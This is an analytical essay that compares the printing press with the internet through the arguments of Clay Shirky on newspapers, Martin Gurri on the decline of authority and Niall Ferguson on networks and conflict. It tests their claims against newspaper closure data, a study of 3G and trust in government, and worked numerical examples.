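# The printing press as a model for the internet: Shirky, Gurri and Ferguson

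## Where did the comparison come from, and what did Shirky use it to show?

Writers have compared the internet with the printing press since at least the early 1990s, usually to guess what the internet would do to existing institutions. Three versions became widely known, all drawing on the same two centuries of European history. Clay Shirky, who taught courses on networks at New York University, applied the comparison to newspapers in 2009. Martin Gurri, a former CIA media analyst, used it in *The Revolt of the Public* (2014) to explain why people had stopped trusting governments and experts. The historian Niall Ferguson used it in *The Square and the Tower* (2017) to argue that wider connection brings conflict.

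### Printing in Europe, 1450 to 1648

Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable metal type in Mainz by the early 1450s, and within fifty years printers had spread the technique across Europe. In *The Information Age and the Printing Press*, James Dewar (1998) repeats an estimate that presses produced as many books in those fifty years as scribes had copied in the previous thousand. He warns that hard statistics are scarce and that the figure is only a rough order of magnitude.

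In 1517 Martin Luther, a friar and professor at Wittenberg, wrote ninety-five theses against the sale of indulgences, by which the Church offered to remit punishment for sin. Printers in several cities soon reprinted them, and Luther went on to write in German for lay readers. His protest grew into the Reformation, the split in Western Christianity that produced the Protestant churches. Wars of religion between and within Catholic and Protestant states followed, beginning in the 1520s and lasting until the Thirty Years' War ended in 1648.

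The American historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) that printing caused a great deal of this. She pointed to three effects. Dissemination put many texts on one scholar's desk, where he could compare them. Standardisation gave readers in distant cities the same page, map or table to discuss. Fixity was her term for the way printing preserved a text in many matching copies, so that later readers could correct and build on it. Scribes passed on the errors in their manuscripts and added some of their own, so knowledge decayed as people copied it, whereas printers could ask readers for corrections and put them into the next edition. Botanists knew about 600 kinds of plant in the Middle Ages and had catalogued some 6,000 by 1623.

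Historians already agreed that the press had spread Luther's message. Eisenstein argued that it also helped to produce the message, because printed Bibles and editions of the church fathers exposed awkward differences between texts on which doctrine depended. She conceded that book culture changed fairly little in the first century of printing. Other historians have disputed how much she could reasonably attribute to the press.

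### Dewar's version, eleven years before Shirky

Dewar worked at RAND, an American research institute, and wrote his paper on a four-week grant. His colleague Carl Builder had already suggested in 1993 that information technology might weaken the nation-state as the press had weakened the Catholic Church. Dewar argued that the press was the first true one-to-many medium and that networked computers are the first true many-to-many medium, so he expected changes of similar depth. He called this "speculation of the highest order".

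Dewar drew two conclusions from the history. One was that unintended effects would outweigh intended ones. Erasmus set out to correct the text of the Bible and Copernicus to repair Ptolemy's astronomy, but their work helped to bring about the Reformation and the sun-centred model of the universe. Dewar saw the same pattern in computing. The American military research agency that built ARPANET, the internet's ancestor, wanted to share computing power over long distances, but by the second year people were using it mainly to send messages. The physicists who devised the web's page format wanted to link up their own colleagues. If this pattern holds, extrapolating from what a technology can do will mislead, the full effects will take decades to appear, and governments should try many small experiments and watch for surprises.

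His other conclusion was that governments should regulate the internet as little as possible, because the countries that had regulated printing least had gained most. The evidence for this is thinner than he suggests. Catholic censorship did hamper scientific printing while Dutch printers carried on, and Islamic empires suppressed the press for centuries. But he explains China's case by the thousands of characters in its script and its watery inks, and Korea's by scholars' attachment to Chinese characters, neither of which is regulation. He also concedes that Eisenstein had said little about the propaganda wars and other abuses that came with print, and he leaves for later how people dealt with them. So he weighed the benefits of a free press without examining its harms. And if unintended effects really do dominate, it is hard to see how he could be so sure what leaving the internet alone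 would do.

The conclusion about unintended effects has lasted better, and Shirky's essay is in large part a more vivid statement of it.

### Shirky's essay of March 2009

Shirky (2009) writes in *Newspapers and Thinking the Unthinkable* that newspapers saw the internet coming a long way off. In 1993 the Knight-Ridder chain investigated unauthorised copying of Dave Barry's humour column. It found an online discussion group, a mailing list with 2,000 readers, and a teenager in the Midwest who was copying the column because he loved it and wanted everyone to read it. Gordy Thompson, who managed internet services at the New York Times, told Shirky that a business had a problem when a 14-year-old could wreck it out of affection.

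The newspaper industry made several plans for the internet. It could partner with America Online, a subscription service that was tidier than the open internet. It could also teach readers about copyright, charge them tiny sums for each article, rely on advertising alone as radio did, press technology firms to build machines that were worse at copying, or sue. Shirky objects that these were all the same plan, because each assumed that the newspaper, as a general package of news and opinion from one publisher, was sound and only needed a new means of delivery.

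Newsrooms hardly discussed the chance that every plan would fail, which Shirky calls the unthinkable scenario. In it, people share more and more despite lawsuits, they dislike closed services and small payments, and technology firms decline to side with publishers. Online advertising becomes more efficient, which hurts newspapers because they had profited from the inefficiency. By 2009 most of this had happened. Shirky adds that managers had treated employees as cranks if they described it accurately and as visionaries if they promised a rescue.

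Shirky then turns to Eisenstein, who had complained in her preface that nobody had surveyed the consequences of the shift from manuscript to print. He takes a slightly different point from her book, that historians had described Europe before and after printing but skipped the confusion in between, which he places around 1500. People read the Bible in their own languages and argued over whether that was a good thing. Scholars with printed copies of Aristotle and the physician Galen found that the two disagreed, and trusted both less. For years Luther and the Church each denied that anyone intended a split. Shirky concludes that a revolution breaks the old arrangements before anyone can build new ones, and that the people taking part cannot tell which of their experiments matter.

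Shirky's example of an experiment that mattered is the octavo, a book small enough to carry around, which he credits to the Venetian printer Aldus Manutius. Printers had made small books before, but in 1501 Aldus began issuing the Greek and Latin classics in that size. Shrinking a book looked trivial, yet cheaper and more portable books widened the market for every publisher and gave more people a reason to learn to read. The modern counterpart is craigslist, the site for classified advertisements, which in 1996 was a year old and ran on mailing lists. Shirky thinks a well-informed person asked about its future then would have said something vague about the power of mailing lists, and that nobody would have predicted that it would spread to hundreds of cities and that people would come to rely on it.

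Pairing the octavo with craigslist is a bit awkward, because the octavo enlarged the market for publishers, while craigslist took away one of newspapers' best sources of income and produced no reporting of its own. Craigslist is a good example of an important thing that looked minor at the time, but it doesn't help much in showing what might replace newspapers.

### The town with two newspapers

The essay also makes an economic argument that doesn't depend on the history. Presses are very expensive to buy and run, and Shirky asks the reader to imagine a town with two evenly matched papers. He gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose each paper spends $10,000 a day on its press, building and staff, however many copies it sells, and earns 40 cents a copy from readers and advertisers after paying for paper and ink. With 30,000 buyers, each paper earns $12,000 a day, leaving a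 profit of $2,000.

Then one of them breaks a big story and takes 3,000 readers from the other. Its profit rises to $3,200 and its rival's falls to $800. Advertisers prefer the larger paper, which also has more money for reporters, and another 3,000 readers switch to it. The rival now brings in $9,600, which doesn't cover its costs, and it closes. If the survivor picks up all the readers, it sells 60,000 copies and makes $14,000 a day, compared with the $4,000 the two papers had made together. A new competitor has to find 25,000 buyers to break even.

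The survivor could spend that surplus on things no advertiser had asked for. Shirky's example is Wal-Mart, whose money helped pay for news bureaus in Baghdad. Wal-Mart advertised because it had few other ways to show its goods to shoppers, not because it was interested in news from Iraq. In a talk at Harvard that September, transcribed in Nieman Lab's *Clay Shirky* (2009), he added that newspapers could risk annoying their advertisers. When Ford warned the New York Times that it might withdraw its advertising over stories about vehicles rolling over, the paper in effect told it to go ahead. Once shops, employers and people selling bicycles could reach the people they wanted online, they stopped paying for the rest of the newspaper. Shirky calls the whole arrangement an accident that lasted about a century.

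### Two claims, and whether anyone can test them

Shirky claims that no general model will replace the one the internet broke, and that nobody can identify the successor in advance. He combines these claims in the line "Nothing will work, but everything might", but they rest on different evidence. The economics of presses supports the first claim, and the history of 1500 is almost the only support for the second.

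The negative claim is fairly simple to test by counting newspapers and checking whether some way of paying for them has spread. The claim that nobody knows what will replace them is harder to test. Shirky referred only to the next few decades and gave no date by which the successor should be visible. If people recognise turning points only afterwards, failing to find one may just mean that it is too early. A correct forecast would not refute him either, since among enough forecasters somebody will be right by luck. A fair test would take many specific forecasts made before the event and check whether any type of forecaster did reliably better than the others.

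Shirky did not quite keep to the claim. He made a reasonably specific forecast that there would be decades of "overlapping special cases", many of them dependent on amateurs, sponsors, grants and endowments.

The website Edge published replies alongside Shirky's essay, and two of these replies also made forecasts. Nicholas Carr, who writes about technology, agreed that the newspaper business was in upheaval but thought Shirky had predicted, without acknowledging it, that large companies of professional journalists would not survive. Carr thought they had a good chance of still producing much of the news in twenty years. He blamed the upheaval on a glut of news. Papers that had each served one area were suddenly competing for the same readers, and on the day he wrote, Google News offered him 5,850 articles about one proposed tax on bonuses. Nobody can charge for a story with thousands of substitutes.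 He expected the glut to end as papers closed and reporters lost their jobs. The remaining companies could then sell subscriptions and get decent advertising rates again, perhaps with a smaller and more elite readership.

Carr also thought Shirky had left out half of the history. He argued that cheap copying did not ruin publishing because governments created copyright, and that copying and copyright together made the modern publishing industry. The objection is fair, but the dates also support Shirky. Dewar records that a Venetian printer obtained an exclusive right to print and sell a book in 1469, less than twenty years after Gutenberg started. Britain did not pass a copyright law until 1710. Printers had some protection early on, but the settled system Carr has in mind took two and a half centuries to develop. Dewar had expected copyright to fail altogether on computer networks.

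Marc Frons, then a technology executive at the New York Times, was more optimistic. He expected a few newspapers to go fully digital with their newsrooms largely intact. He thought a sustainable model for high-quality, internet-only news would appear sooner than people expected, perhaps two or three years after the recession (about 2011 or 2012). Advertising would provide most of the money and subscriptions a little.

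A response on a London School of Economics (LSE) blog objected more to the essay's mood than to its content. It called Shirky rather fatalistic and pointed out that people in 1500 did not simply wait to see what printing would bring. It guessed that much of the existing media would survive to 2020, though greatly diminished. It also repeated a complaint by the journalism scholar Adrian Monck that standardised printed texts had ended much medieval experimentation, such as the commonplace book, in which readers compiled their own extracts.

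### What happened to the newspapers

The most thorough count of American newspapers comes from Northwestern University's Medill journalism school. About 5,400 remain, down from nearly 9,000 in 2004, according to Medill Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026). Between July 2025 and August 2026, 170 closed. That is close to 150 a year, compared with 136 the year before (Medill's figure, cited in Poynter, 2025), a smaller increase than Medill suggests when it describes a stream becoming a raging river. The number of counties with no local news source rose more sharply, by 26 to 238. Large papers are closing too. Editor and Publisher's *Toledo Blade files notice of Dec. 31 closure* (2026) reports that the Blade, in Ohio, plans to stop publishing at the end of 2026 and lay off 116 people.

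Newspaper jobs have fallen faster than the number of newspapers. Newspapers employed 365,460 people in 2005 and 91,500 in 2024, a drop of 75%, according to federal data in the *Courier-Herald*. A separate monthly series, quoted in *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025*, shows a further fall from 85,700 to a preliminary 78,800 during 2025. Those totals include printers, drivers and sales staff. The latest count for journalists alone is from 2023, when newspaper newsrooms employed just under 30,000, compared with 75,000 in 2005, according to *Confronting the Future of Local News*. That is a loss of about 60%, smaller than the loss across the industry.

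The New York Times had 13.76 million subscribers in the third quarter of 2026, as Owen (2026) reports in *The New York Times stays on track to reach 15 million subscribers*, and 13.22 million of them took no print edition. Digital subscriptions brought in $421.3 million that quarter, according to 久遠 (2026) in *ニューヨーク・タイムズ、デジタル購読者42万人純増で総購読者1376万人に 営業利益16.4%増*. That was about 55% of the company's total revenue, which Press.pl (2026) puts at $768.5 million in *"The New York Times" w III kwartale zyskał ok. 420 tys. subskrybentów*.

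Frons, who worked at the Times, was right that a few papers would survive, but he expected them to rely mainly on advertising, with subscriptions as a supplement. The Times later found a profitable model in which subscriptions are the main source of income and advertising is the supplement. BuzzFeed News, one of the best-known attempts at the model Frons described, closed in 2023.

Carr's prediction has held up better. Large, conventionally organised news companies have survived and charge for access, and only a minority of their readers pay. Medill Local News Initiative cites surveys in which fewer than one in five Americans pays for news. His explanation looks weaker. If scarcity had restored publishers' power over prices, the remaining local papers should be recovering as their neighbours close. Instead, industry analysts expect newspaper revenue to fall by about 5% in 2026, and Medill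 also found a 50% drop in traffic to local newspapers' websites, according to Editor and Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026). A glut of news may never have been the local papers' main problem, since few other outlets covered their town councils. The new copyright settlement is not in place either. Owen reports that the Times has spent $36.7 million on lawsuits over generative AI since 2024, and it is still in court with OpenAI.

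Shirky's negative claim has held up well in general. Seventeen years later, there is still no way of paying for local newspapers that works in most places. He had already softened the claim in the Nieman Lab transcript, saying that many papers would disappear but not all. He was wrong about the Times. His essay dismisses charging for its journalism as a desperate hope because the paper had tried twice and failed, but it tried again in 2011 and succeeded. In the September talk, he also scorned bundling news with crosswords, which he thought made sense only in print. The Times now sells its news together with games and recipes.

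This counts against the strong form of the claim about ignorance. For a handful of large papers, the successor was an idea that everyone in the industry already knew, and Carr had said it would work once enough competitors had gone. The two forecasts support only a weaker form of the claim, that in 2009 there was no good way to tell that Carr's forecast deserved more trust than that of Frons, who knew the business from inside.

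The question Shirky declined to answer is still open for local news. The Medill Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) counts 287 local start-ups between 2022 and 2026, and Fortune (2025) reported that the great majority of new digital sites were in cities and suburbs, while the worst shortages are rural. Closures in 2026 left a 130-mile stretch of southern Illinois with almost no local reporting. A press foundation has used a $100,000 grant to start a non-profit service there that aims to employ students and freelancers. The service is the kind of special case Shirky predicted, but it is small compared with the outlets that closed.

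## Why does Gurri think the internet weakens authority, as printing did?

Shirky wrote about one broken institution, the newspaper. Gurri thinks governments, universities, corporations and scientific bodies are in the same trouble, because each relied on a near-monopoly of information in its own field, which the internet has ended.

Gurri formed this view during his many years in a small part of the CIA that analysed newspapers and broadcasts from around the world. He told Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Martin Gurri on the revolt of the public & crisis of authority*, that when he started, everything of interest to the American government in one country's media made a small daily package. Later, even countries with few newspapers or stations of their own were flooded with information, and he and his colleagues saw political turbulence follow it from country to country. He put *The Revolt of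 the Public* on Amazon as an e-book in 2014 without looking for a publisher. He recalls in The Republic of Letters' *An Interview With Martin Gurri* that it sold slowly until Donald Trump's rise in 2016. Stripe Press reissued it in 2018 with new material on Trump and Brexit.

### Five waves of information

Gurri argues that information has grown in great waves, and he ties a political change to each. Writing led to governments that depended on a caste of mandarins or priests. The alphabet made the classical republics workable, since they needed citizens who could read. Printing was the third wave and "probably the most disruptive of all". He doubts that the Reformation, modern science or the American and French revolutions could have happened without printed books and pamphlets. Mass media came next, with a few senders and a huge audience that could only listen, and he associates them with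 mass parties and other steep hierarchies. The Fifth Wave is digital, although he thinks satellite television started the explosion of information in the 1990s, before most people had the internet.

Printing is therefore less important to Gurri's argument than to Shirky's. Gurri treats it as one case in a series and spends only a couple of sentences on it in his opening chapter.

Gurri uses "public" and "authority" in special senses. The public is whoever takes an interest in an affair, not the whole people. He takes this definition from the American journalist Walter Lippmann, who wrote in 1925 that the public can only support or oppose the people who act. Gurri thinks it can now act for itself. Its members are amateurs, and they change from one issue to the next. Authority is the standing that makes people believe a report or obey an order because of its source. Individuals acquire it through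 training and rank, but it lasts only in institutions.

### From Cronkite to the Israeli tent protests

Gurri's main example of the old authority is Walter Cronkite, who read the evening news on the American network CBS and ended each broadcast with "And that's the way it was." The programme covered the whole world in a few filmed reports lasting under half an hour. Few viewers found this odd, because the two rival networks carried the same news and nobody at home could see what all three had left out. Polls named Cronkite the most trusted man in America. Gurri thinks most of that trust came from scarcity, because people believe a source more readily when they have nothing to check it against.

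Once other sources multiply, people start to notice errors and omissions. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2021), picks out two cases from Gurri's book. After the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, President Kennedy charmed the press into treating it as a beginner's mistake, and his approval rating rose five points to 83%. When photographs of American soldiers torturing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq leaked in the 2000s, they spread online before officials and editors could agree on how to present them. In Gurri's account, governments had long promised more than they could deliver, and the internet made this harder to hide.

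Gurri thinks people lose trust even in sources that are right, because when there is endless evidence on both sides of any question, every official judgement seems to rest on evidence chosen to suit somebody. He told Wiblin and Harris that 70% to 80% of Americans trusted the government in Kennedy's day and that fewer than 30% do now. That is a large fall, but comparing two dates half a century apart can't separate the internet's effect from those of Vietnam, Watergate and other events in between.

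In the last step, people who have lost trust find each other online and revolt. In 2011 Daphni Leef, a 25-year-old video editor in Israel who could not afford a flat near her job, started a Facebook page calling for protests about the cost of living. Soon 300,000 people were marching, and public support was 88% in one poll. Leef and the other spokespeople drew attention but could not make decisions for the other protesters, who quarrelled over whether to negotiate at all. Gurri says in The Pull Request's *The Prophet of the Revolt* that when the government offered to meet the protesters' demands, they showed little interest in working out what those demands were.

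He calls this stance negation. Online crowds can gather without a leader, an organisation or a programme, which lets them surprise the authorities but leaves nobody to negotiate or govern afterwards. People with very different politics can march together as long as they discuss only what they are against. For Gurri, negation becomes nihilism when people see smashing institutions as progress in itself, with nothing to put in their place. He values liberal democracy and fears that this nihilism could end it.

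### Is the amount of information the cause?

Gurri supports the idea of a wave with figures from *How Much Information? 2003*, a University of California, Berkeley, study by Lyman and Varian (2003). He writes that the world generated more information in 2001 than in all earlier history, and that the total doubled again in 2002, growing by about 23 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes).

The study does not support Gurri's claim that the total of everything ever recorded doubled twice in two years. It compares 1999 with 2002, so it can't show what happened in 2001 alone. It found that the amount of new information people stored each year about doubled over those three years, growing roughly 30% a year. That is growth in yearly output, not in the total. Gurri may have mixed up two Berkeley figures. According to KDnuggets' *About 24 exabytes of data have been produced by the human race*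 (2002), an earlier Berkeley study had put the total for all of human history at about 24 exabytes, which is close to the amount he gives for 2002. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, he dated the doublings to 2002 and 2003 instead.

*How Much Information? 2003* supports the figure of 23 exabytes, but most of it was telephone calls. About 5 exabytes were stored, mostly on hard disks, and nearly 18 passed through telephones, broadcasting and the internet. Telephone calls made up 17.3 of those, or three-quarters of Gurri's total, and private calls do very little to expose a president's mistakes to the public. The public web is closer to what he has in mind, and it grew quickly, from between 20 and 50 terabytes in 2000 to 167 in 2003. The world's 2.9 million active blogs held about 81 gigabytes, a few billionths of the 23 exabytes. If amateur writers helped to end the journalists' monopoly,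 as Gurri believes, the number of bytes is a poor measure of their effect.

Gurri's own series of information waves also shows that a greater volume of information can't weaken authority by itself, because two of the four earlier waves strengthened it. Writing put power in the hands of a few. Mass media multiplied information, yet he describes the age of Cronkite as the high point of central authority.

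Gurri has since given a better answer, telling The Republic of Letters that the internet changed the structure of information, which shapes how people behave. Broadcasting sends one message to millions of people who can't reply, whereas people on the internet can reply and talk to one another.

This accounts for television but makes printing harder to explain. Dewar called the press the first true one-to-many medium, and in that respect a pamphlet is more like a newscast than a Facebook group. Most of Luther's readers could not reply in print. Satellite television is also one-to-many, and Gurri credits it with breaking the Egyptian state's hold on viewers in Cairo, who went from two state channels in the 1980s to more than 400 stations by the 2000s. Printing, satellite television and the internet each produced many sources that no single authority controlled. American television, by contrast,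 had three networks carrying the same news. Gurri himself says that authority depends on monopoly, and that idea fits his cases better than volume or two-way communication.

The same interviewer asked whether the theory leaves people any choice, since it can sound as if the press produces Luther and the internet produces Trump. Gurri replied that nothing in human affairs is predetermined, and that if media structures settled events, the CIA would have had a better record of predicting them. He said the structure "sets the stage" by ruling out some possibilities and encouraging others, and people choose among those that remain. This is sensible, but it weakens the theory as an explanation of any particular event. If the internet only made a revolt more likely, something else has to explain why it happened in one country and not in its neighbour.

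### What mobile internet did to trust in governments

Researchers can measure the step from exposure to distrust. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021) quote Gurri's book and test the idea on the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks on which people could browse freely and watch videos. They combined maps of coverage with Gallup interviews of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. They compared changes in opinion in regions that gained a lot of coverage with changes over the same years in regions that gained less, allowing for income, unemployment and other differences.

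They estimate that going from no coverage to full coverage lowers the share of people with confidence in the national government by 6.3 percentage points. Coverage in the average region rose by 39 points over the decade, so the typical fall was about 2.5 points (0.39 × 6.3), from an average of 51%. In rural areas the fall was 3.5 points.

Phone companies might have built 3G first where governments were already losing support, so Guriev and colleagues checked for this in several ways. Next year's 3G coverage did not predict this year's approval. The older 2G networks, which carried calls and texts but very little of the web, did not lower approval. 3G also did not change people's confidence in the local police, whom they can judge without the internet. The economists also used lightning to estimate the effect, because it damages equipment and slows the building of networks, especially in poorer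 countries, but has no obvious direct effect on what people think of their government. This method gave a larger fall in approval. These checks make it fairly convincing that 3G caused the drop.

Where governments censored the internet, 3G still brought more people online, but approval did not fall. Where the internet was free, approval fell more in countries whose governments controlled the press and television. Both results are what one would expect if authority rests on monopoly, because a new source should damage authority most where there are few other independent sources, and not at all where the state controls the new source too.

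The effect also depended on actual corruption. Guriev and colleagues used an index of corruption incidents drawn from analysts' reports to investors, which does not depend on public opinion. In regions with full 3G coverage, a typical (one-standard-deviation) rise in the index reduced the share of people who thought their government clean by 2.9 percentage points. In regions without 3G, the change was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. So people were learning about real misconduct, though the researchers could not test how much false stories contributed to the effect.

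In the eight least corrupt countries, among them Denmark, Switzerland, Germany and Japan, 3G raised approval of government. This fits poorly with Gurri's claim that the more information spreads, the more illegitimate "any political status quo will appear." Guriev and colleagues suggest that people compare what they read with what they already believed. Someone who expected officials to be corrupt may think better of the government at home after reading mostly about worse officials abroad.

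The study therefore supports two of Gurri's claims, that new sources expose failures and that exposure lowers trust, but only where there is something to expose and the state lets people see it. Full 3G coverage lowers confidence by only about 6 points, while Gurri's American figures fall by 40 points or more. In Europe, the average effect was close to zero outside rural areas. The internet as a whole may have had a larger effect than 3G alone, since many people were already online when the study began.

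The evidence on revolt is more mixed. In 102 European elections, the decade's growth in 3G reduced the ruling party's vote by an average of 4.7 points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Populists in government also lost votes, which looks like the public turning against whoever is in charge. But a vote for a populist party is still a vote for leaders with a platform. The study also found no effect on approval among people with a university education, whereas Gurri says the crowds in these revolts are mostly middle-class graduates. These findings could both be true, because a motivated minority can organise a protest without changing average opinion, but then we can learn little about the protests themselves from the 3G results.

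### Do the protesters want nothing?

Several reviewers thought Gurri had underrated the protesters. The economist Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Book Review* (2019), pointed out that the Arab Spring brought Tunisia the beginnings of a democracy and that the Tea Party, an American movement against taxes and spending, seemed to have pushed President Obama into cuts. He also suggested that Occupy Wall Street had helped to pass the Dodd-Frank banking law, but conceded the mistake when a reader noted that the law dates from 2010 and the protests from 2011. Alexander added that much of what angry Americans ask for, such as universal health care, already exists in other countries, so it is hard to call their demands nihilistic.

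By Smith's summary, Gurri replied partly that the public often doesn't want real change and mainly wants to be angry and feel important. That may describe some protesters, but anyone can use it to dismiss any demand, and it makes the claim very difficult to test. The Israeli protest fits Gurri's description well but Tunisia doesn't, so negation looks more like a weakness of some leaderless movements than a general trait of a connected public.

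Smith also doubts that any of this is new. In 1848 revolutions broke out across Europe without central direction, and the late 1960s and 1970s brought riots and thousands of bombings a year, few of them coordinated by any organisation. People managed this with pamphlets, newspapers and word of mouth. Gurri remembers the protests of 1968 differently, as the work of organisations with plans and mimeograph machines. Smith wonders whether each improvement in communication sets off a period of disorder that institutions eventually learn to contain. If so, the comparison with printing would still hold, but the outlook would be much less gloomy.

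### Did Gurri predict this or describe it?

Gurri's reputation rests largely on the belief that he foresaw Trump and Brexit. Alexander was not sure the book had predicted anything. He wrote that its claims would have been prophetic in 2000 and obvious in 2020, but he could not remember clearly enough how they would have sounded in 2014. The main examples date from 2011, so much of the book describes things that had already happened. Gurri himself told The Pull Request that he "certainly didn't predict Trump" and had missed how quickly the trouble would arrive.

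Gurri did propose one test of his analysis. He said it would be proved wrong if Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, who was then seeking Egypt's presidency, could use repression to build a regime as stable and lasting as those of Nasser and Mubarak. When Alexander wrote in 2021, al-Sisi had been in power for seven years, compared with Nasser's sixteen, so the outcome was still undecided but did not clearly favor Gurri. The 3G results suggest why his analysis might fail the test. Guriev and colleagues list Egypt among the countries that have blocked social media or messaging apps, and they found that 3G did not reduce approval of governments that censored the internet, so a state that can rebuild its monopoly on information online may be able to keep its authority.

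A more basic objection appears in the comments on the economist Robin Hanson's review at Overcoming Bias, in a reply that seems to be Hanson's own. It argues that "against authority" is not a single direction in which people can move, because almost any action can be described as for or against authority. A person in 1450 who knew that printing would turn people against the Church still could not have predicted most of the details of Protestantism. Another commenter, defending Gurri, replied that the theory was never meant to forecast outcomes, and that the Catholic Church might have used the press to revive itself. That defence concedes a lot, because even in Gurri's most disruptive case the rebels had something to put in the old institution's place. Luther's followers rejected the Pope's authority but accepted that of scripture, and soon built churches of their own.

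## Why does Ferguson expect conflict from a more connected world?

Niall Ferguson is mainly interested in the wars of religion that followed the Reformation. He expects the internet to set people against one another in much the same way.

Ferguson made the argument in *The Square and the Tower* (2017) and more briefly in *The False Prophecy of Hyperconnection*, an essay for Foreign Affairs that August. He had moved to Stanford in 2016, and he told Andrew Keen in *Networks* that the overconfidence and ignorance of history he met in Silicon Valley reminded him of Wall Street in the mid-2000s.

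### Two networked eras, with hierarchies in between

Ferguson thinks networks mattered most in two periods. The first began when printing spread in the late fifteenth century and lasted until the end of the eighteenth. From the 1790s to the late 1960s, states and other hierarchies regained control and either shut networks down or absorbed them. Hierarchies were most powerful in the mid-twentieth century, the time of totalitarian governments and total war. The second period began in the 1970s and is still going on.

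The square in Ferguson's title stands for networks and the tower for hierarchies, but he says the contrast is too simple. A network is any set of people or organisations (nodes) and the links between them. A hierarchy is a network with very few sideways links, so almost everything has to pass through one ruling node. In an office where nine clerks deal only with their manager, for example, none of the 36 possible pairs of clerks can exchange a message unless the manager passes it on. If the clerks start talking to each other directly, the manager keeps the same job and title but loses much of this control. Ferguson's extreme examples are Stalin's Soviet Union for a hierarchy and the early internet for a distributed network. He told the Hoover Institution that neither extreme is desirable and that successful institutions tend to mix the two.

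By this definition, a new technology can help either side. Ferguson thinks railways, steamships and telegraphs favoured central control because they ran through hubs such as London, whereas presses were hard to control from the centre. The economist Arnold Kling, who reviewed the book for Econlib, finds this part weak because the internet links computers as equals, but its users don't have to organise themselves that way, and hierarchies can use it too. Ferguson partly agrees. He says the web became hierarchical once Amazon, Google and Facebook grew large, because newcomers tend to link to whoever already has the most links.

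He argues in the Foreign Affairs essay that computers didn't start the second era either, because central control was already weakening and Silicon Valley was a result of this. The American Defense Department was preoccupied with Vietnam and more or less let computer scientists in California build the network they wanted. An institute in Kiev had a similar project, but the Soviet Ministry of Finance shut it down. Later, networks of dissidents brought down communist rule in eastern Europe with almost no advanced technology.

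This usefully corrects the idea that technology drives everything, but it weakens the comparison with printing. The press came before the revolt against the Church, whereas the hierarchies of the second era weakened before most people had heard of the internet. If dissidents who were not allowed to print could help topple governments, it is hard to say how much a new means of communication adds.

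### The argument from homophily

Luther hoped for a "priesthood of all believers", in which Christians would read the Bible for themselves and need no priest between them and God. Ferguson compares this with the "global community" that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, wanted to build. Both men expected wider connection to bring people together. Ferguson told Andrew Shirley (2018), in *The Wealth Report*, that wider connection usually divides people, because they tend to form links with others like themselves, which network scientists call homophily. People in a larger network can more easily find others who already agree with them.

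Ferguson gives no numbers, so here is an invented example. Two camps of five people have a total of six links within the camps and three between them, so a third of all links connect opponents. A new technology makes contact easier, and people use it mostly to find allies. There are now 18 links within the camps and four between them. The average person is linked to 3.6 allies, up from 1.2, and 0.8 opponents, up from 0.6. Contact between the camps has increased, but its share of all links has fallen from 33% to 18% (4 of 22).

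The falling share makes conflict more likely if people judge the other camp by what most of their contacts say about it, but the extra link should help if it is enough to know one or two opponents personally. Ferguson's history gives some support to the second view. He cites the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who showed in 1973 that acquaintances act as bridges between groups of close friends. He credits such ties, for instance among the correspondents of Voltaire and Benjamin Franklin, with carrying the Enlightenment across national borders. That happened in the same networked era as the wars of religion.

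The example also assumes that people keep choosing allies. Ten people can form at most 20 links within the camps and 25 across them, so if everyone were connected to everyone else, 56% of the links would cross the divide. No one in a country of millions gets anywhere near that limit, so homophily can still strongly influence which links form. The argument depends on whom people choose, and a bigger network just gives them more people to choose from.

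Ferguson applies the idea rather loosely to the Reformation. He says the parts of Europe most like urban Germany in population density and literacy took up Protestantism, while more rural regions reacted against it. This describes which places accepted a doctrine, but it doesn't show that Protestants and Catholics had fewer links with each other than before, or that having fewer links led them to fight.

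### What Ferguson thinks is similar and what is different

Ferguson thinks both technologies gave individuals more power. He points out that the output and price of printed books in England between 1490 and 1630 followed much the same path as those of personal computers in the United States between 1977 and 2004, a comparison he takes from the economist Jeremiah Dittmar. He also thinks both helped spread falsehoods and panics, since printers sold books about magic as well as science. He argues that both made it easier for outsiders to interfere in a country's affairs, and likens the Russian hackers of 2016 to the Jesuit priests who threatened the English Reformation.

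Ferguson lists three main differences between printing and the internet. The internet has spread faster and further, and its profits have gone to far fewer people. Gutenberg was effectively bankrupt by 1456, while in 2017 Zuckerberg owned just over 28% of Facebook and was one of the ten richest people in the world. Finally, printing disrupted religion first, whereas the internet disrupted commerce first and politics later.

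Ferguson uses the difference in speed to make a forecast. In The Hindu's *I expect things to get worse before they get better*, he says that the Reformation set off at least 130 years of religious conflict and that events now move about ten times as fast, so the present conflict would last "perhaps 13 years". The analogy is very rough, as he says himself. His price comparison sets 140 years of books beside 27 years of computers, which makes the internet only about five times as fast and the conflict about 25 years long. He also gives no starting date. If the conflict began with the American election of 2016, the 13 years end in 2029, but if it began with Facebook's launch in 2004, they ended in 2017, around the time he was predicting that things would get worse.

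The difference in ownership may matter more than Ferguson allows. Catholic rulers could not destroy Protestant networks even with mass executions. In Ferguson's terms, Facebook's users belong to a more hierarchical network than Luther's readers did. Facebook's owners may not want to calm people down, but a government that wants to change what happens there can regulate one company. Ferguson himself wants governments to make the platforms liable for what they carry, as publishers are.

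### Would five great powers keep the peace?

Ferguson's larger remedy is for a few powerful states to keep order. In the book's conclusion, which Big Think published in adapted form, he argues that leaving the world to networks leads to anarchy. After Napoleon's defeat, Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia agreed at the Congress of Vienna to maintain order together, and there was no world war until 1914. He would like the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) to do the same today, since all have an interest in stopping jihadists, criminals and attacks on computer networks.

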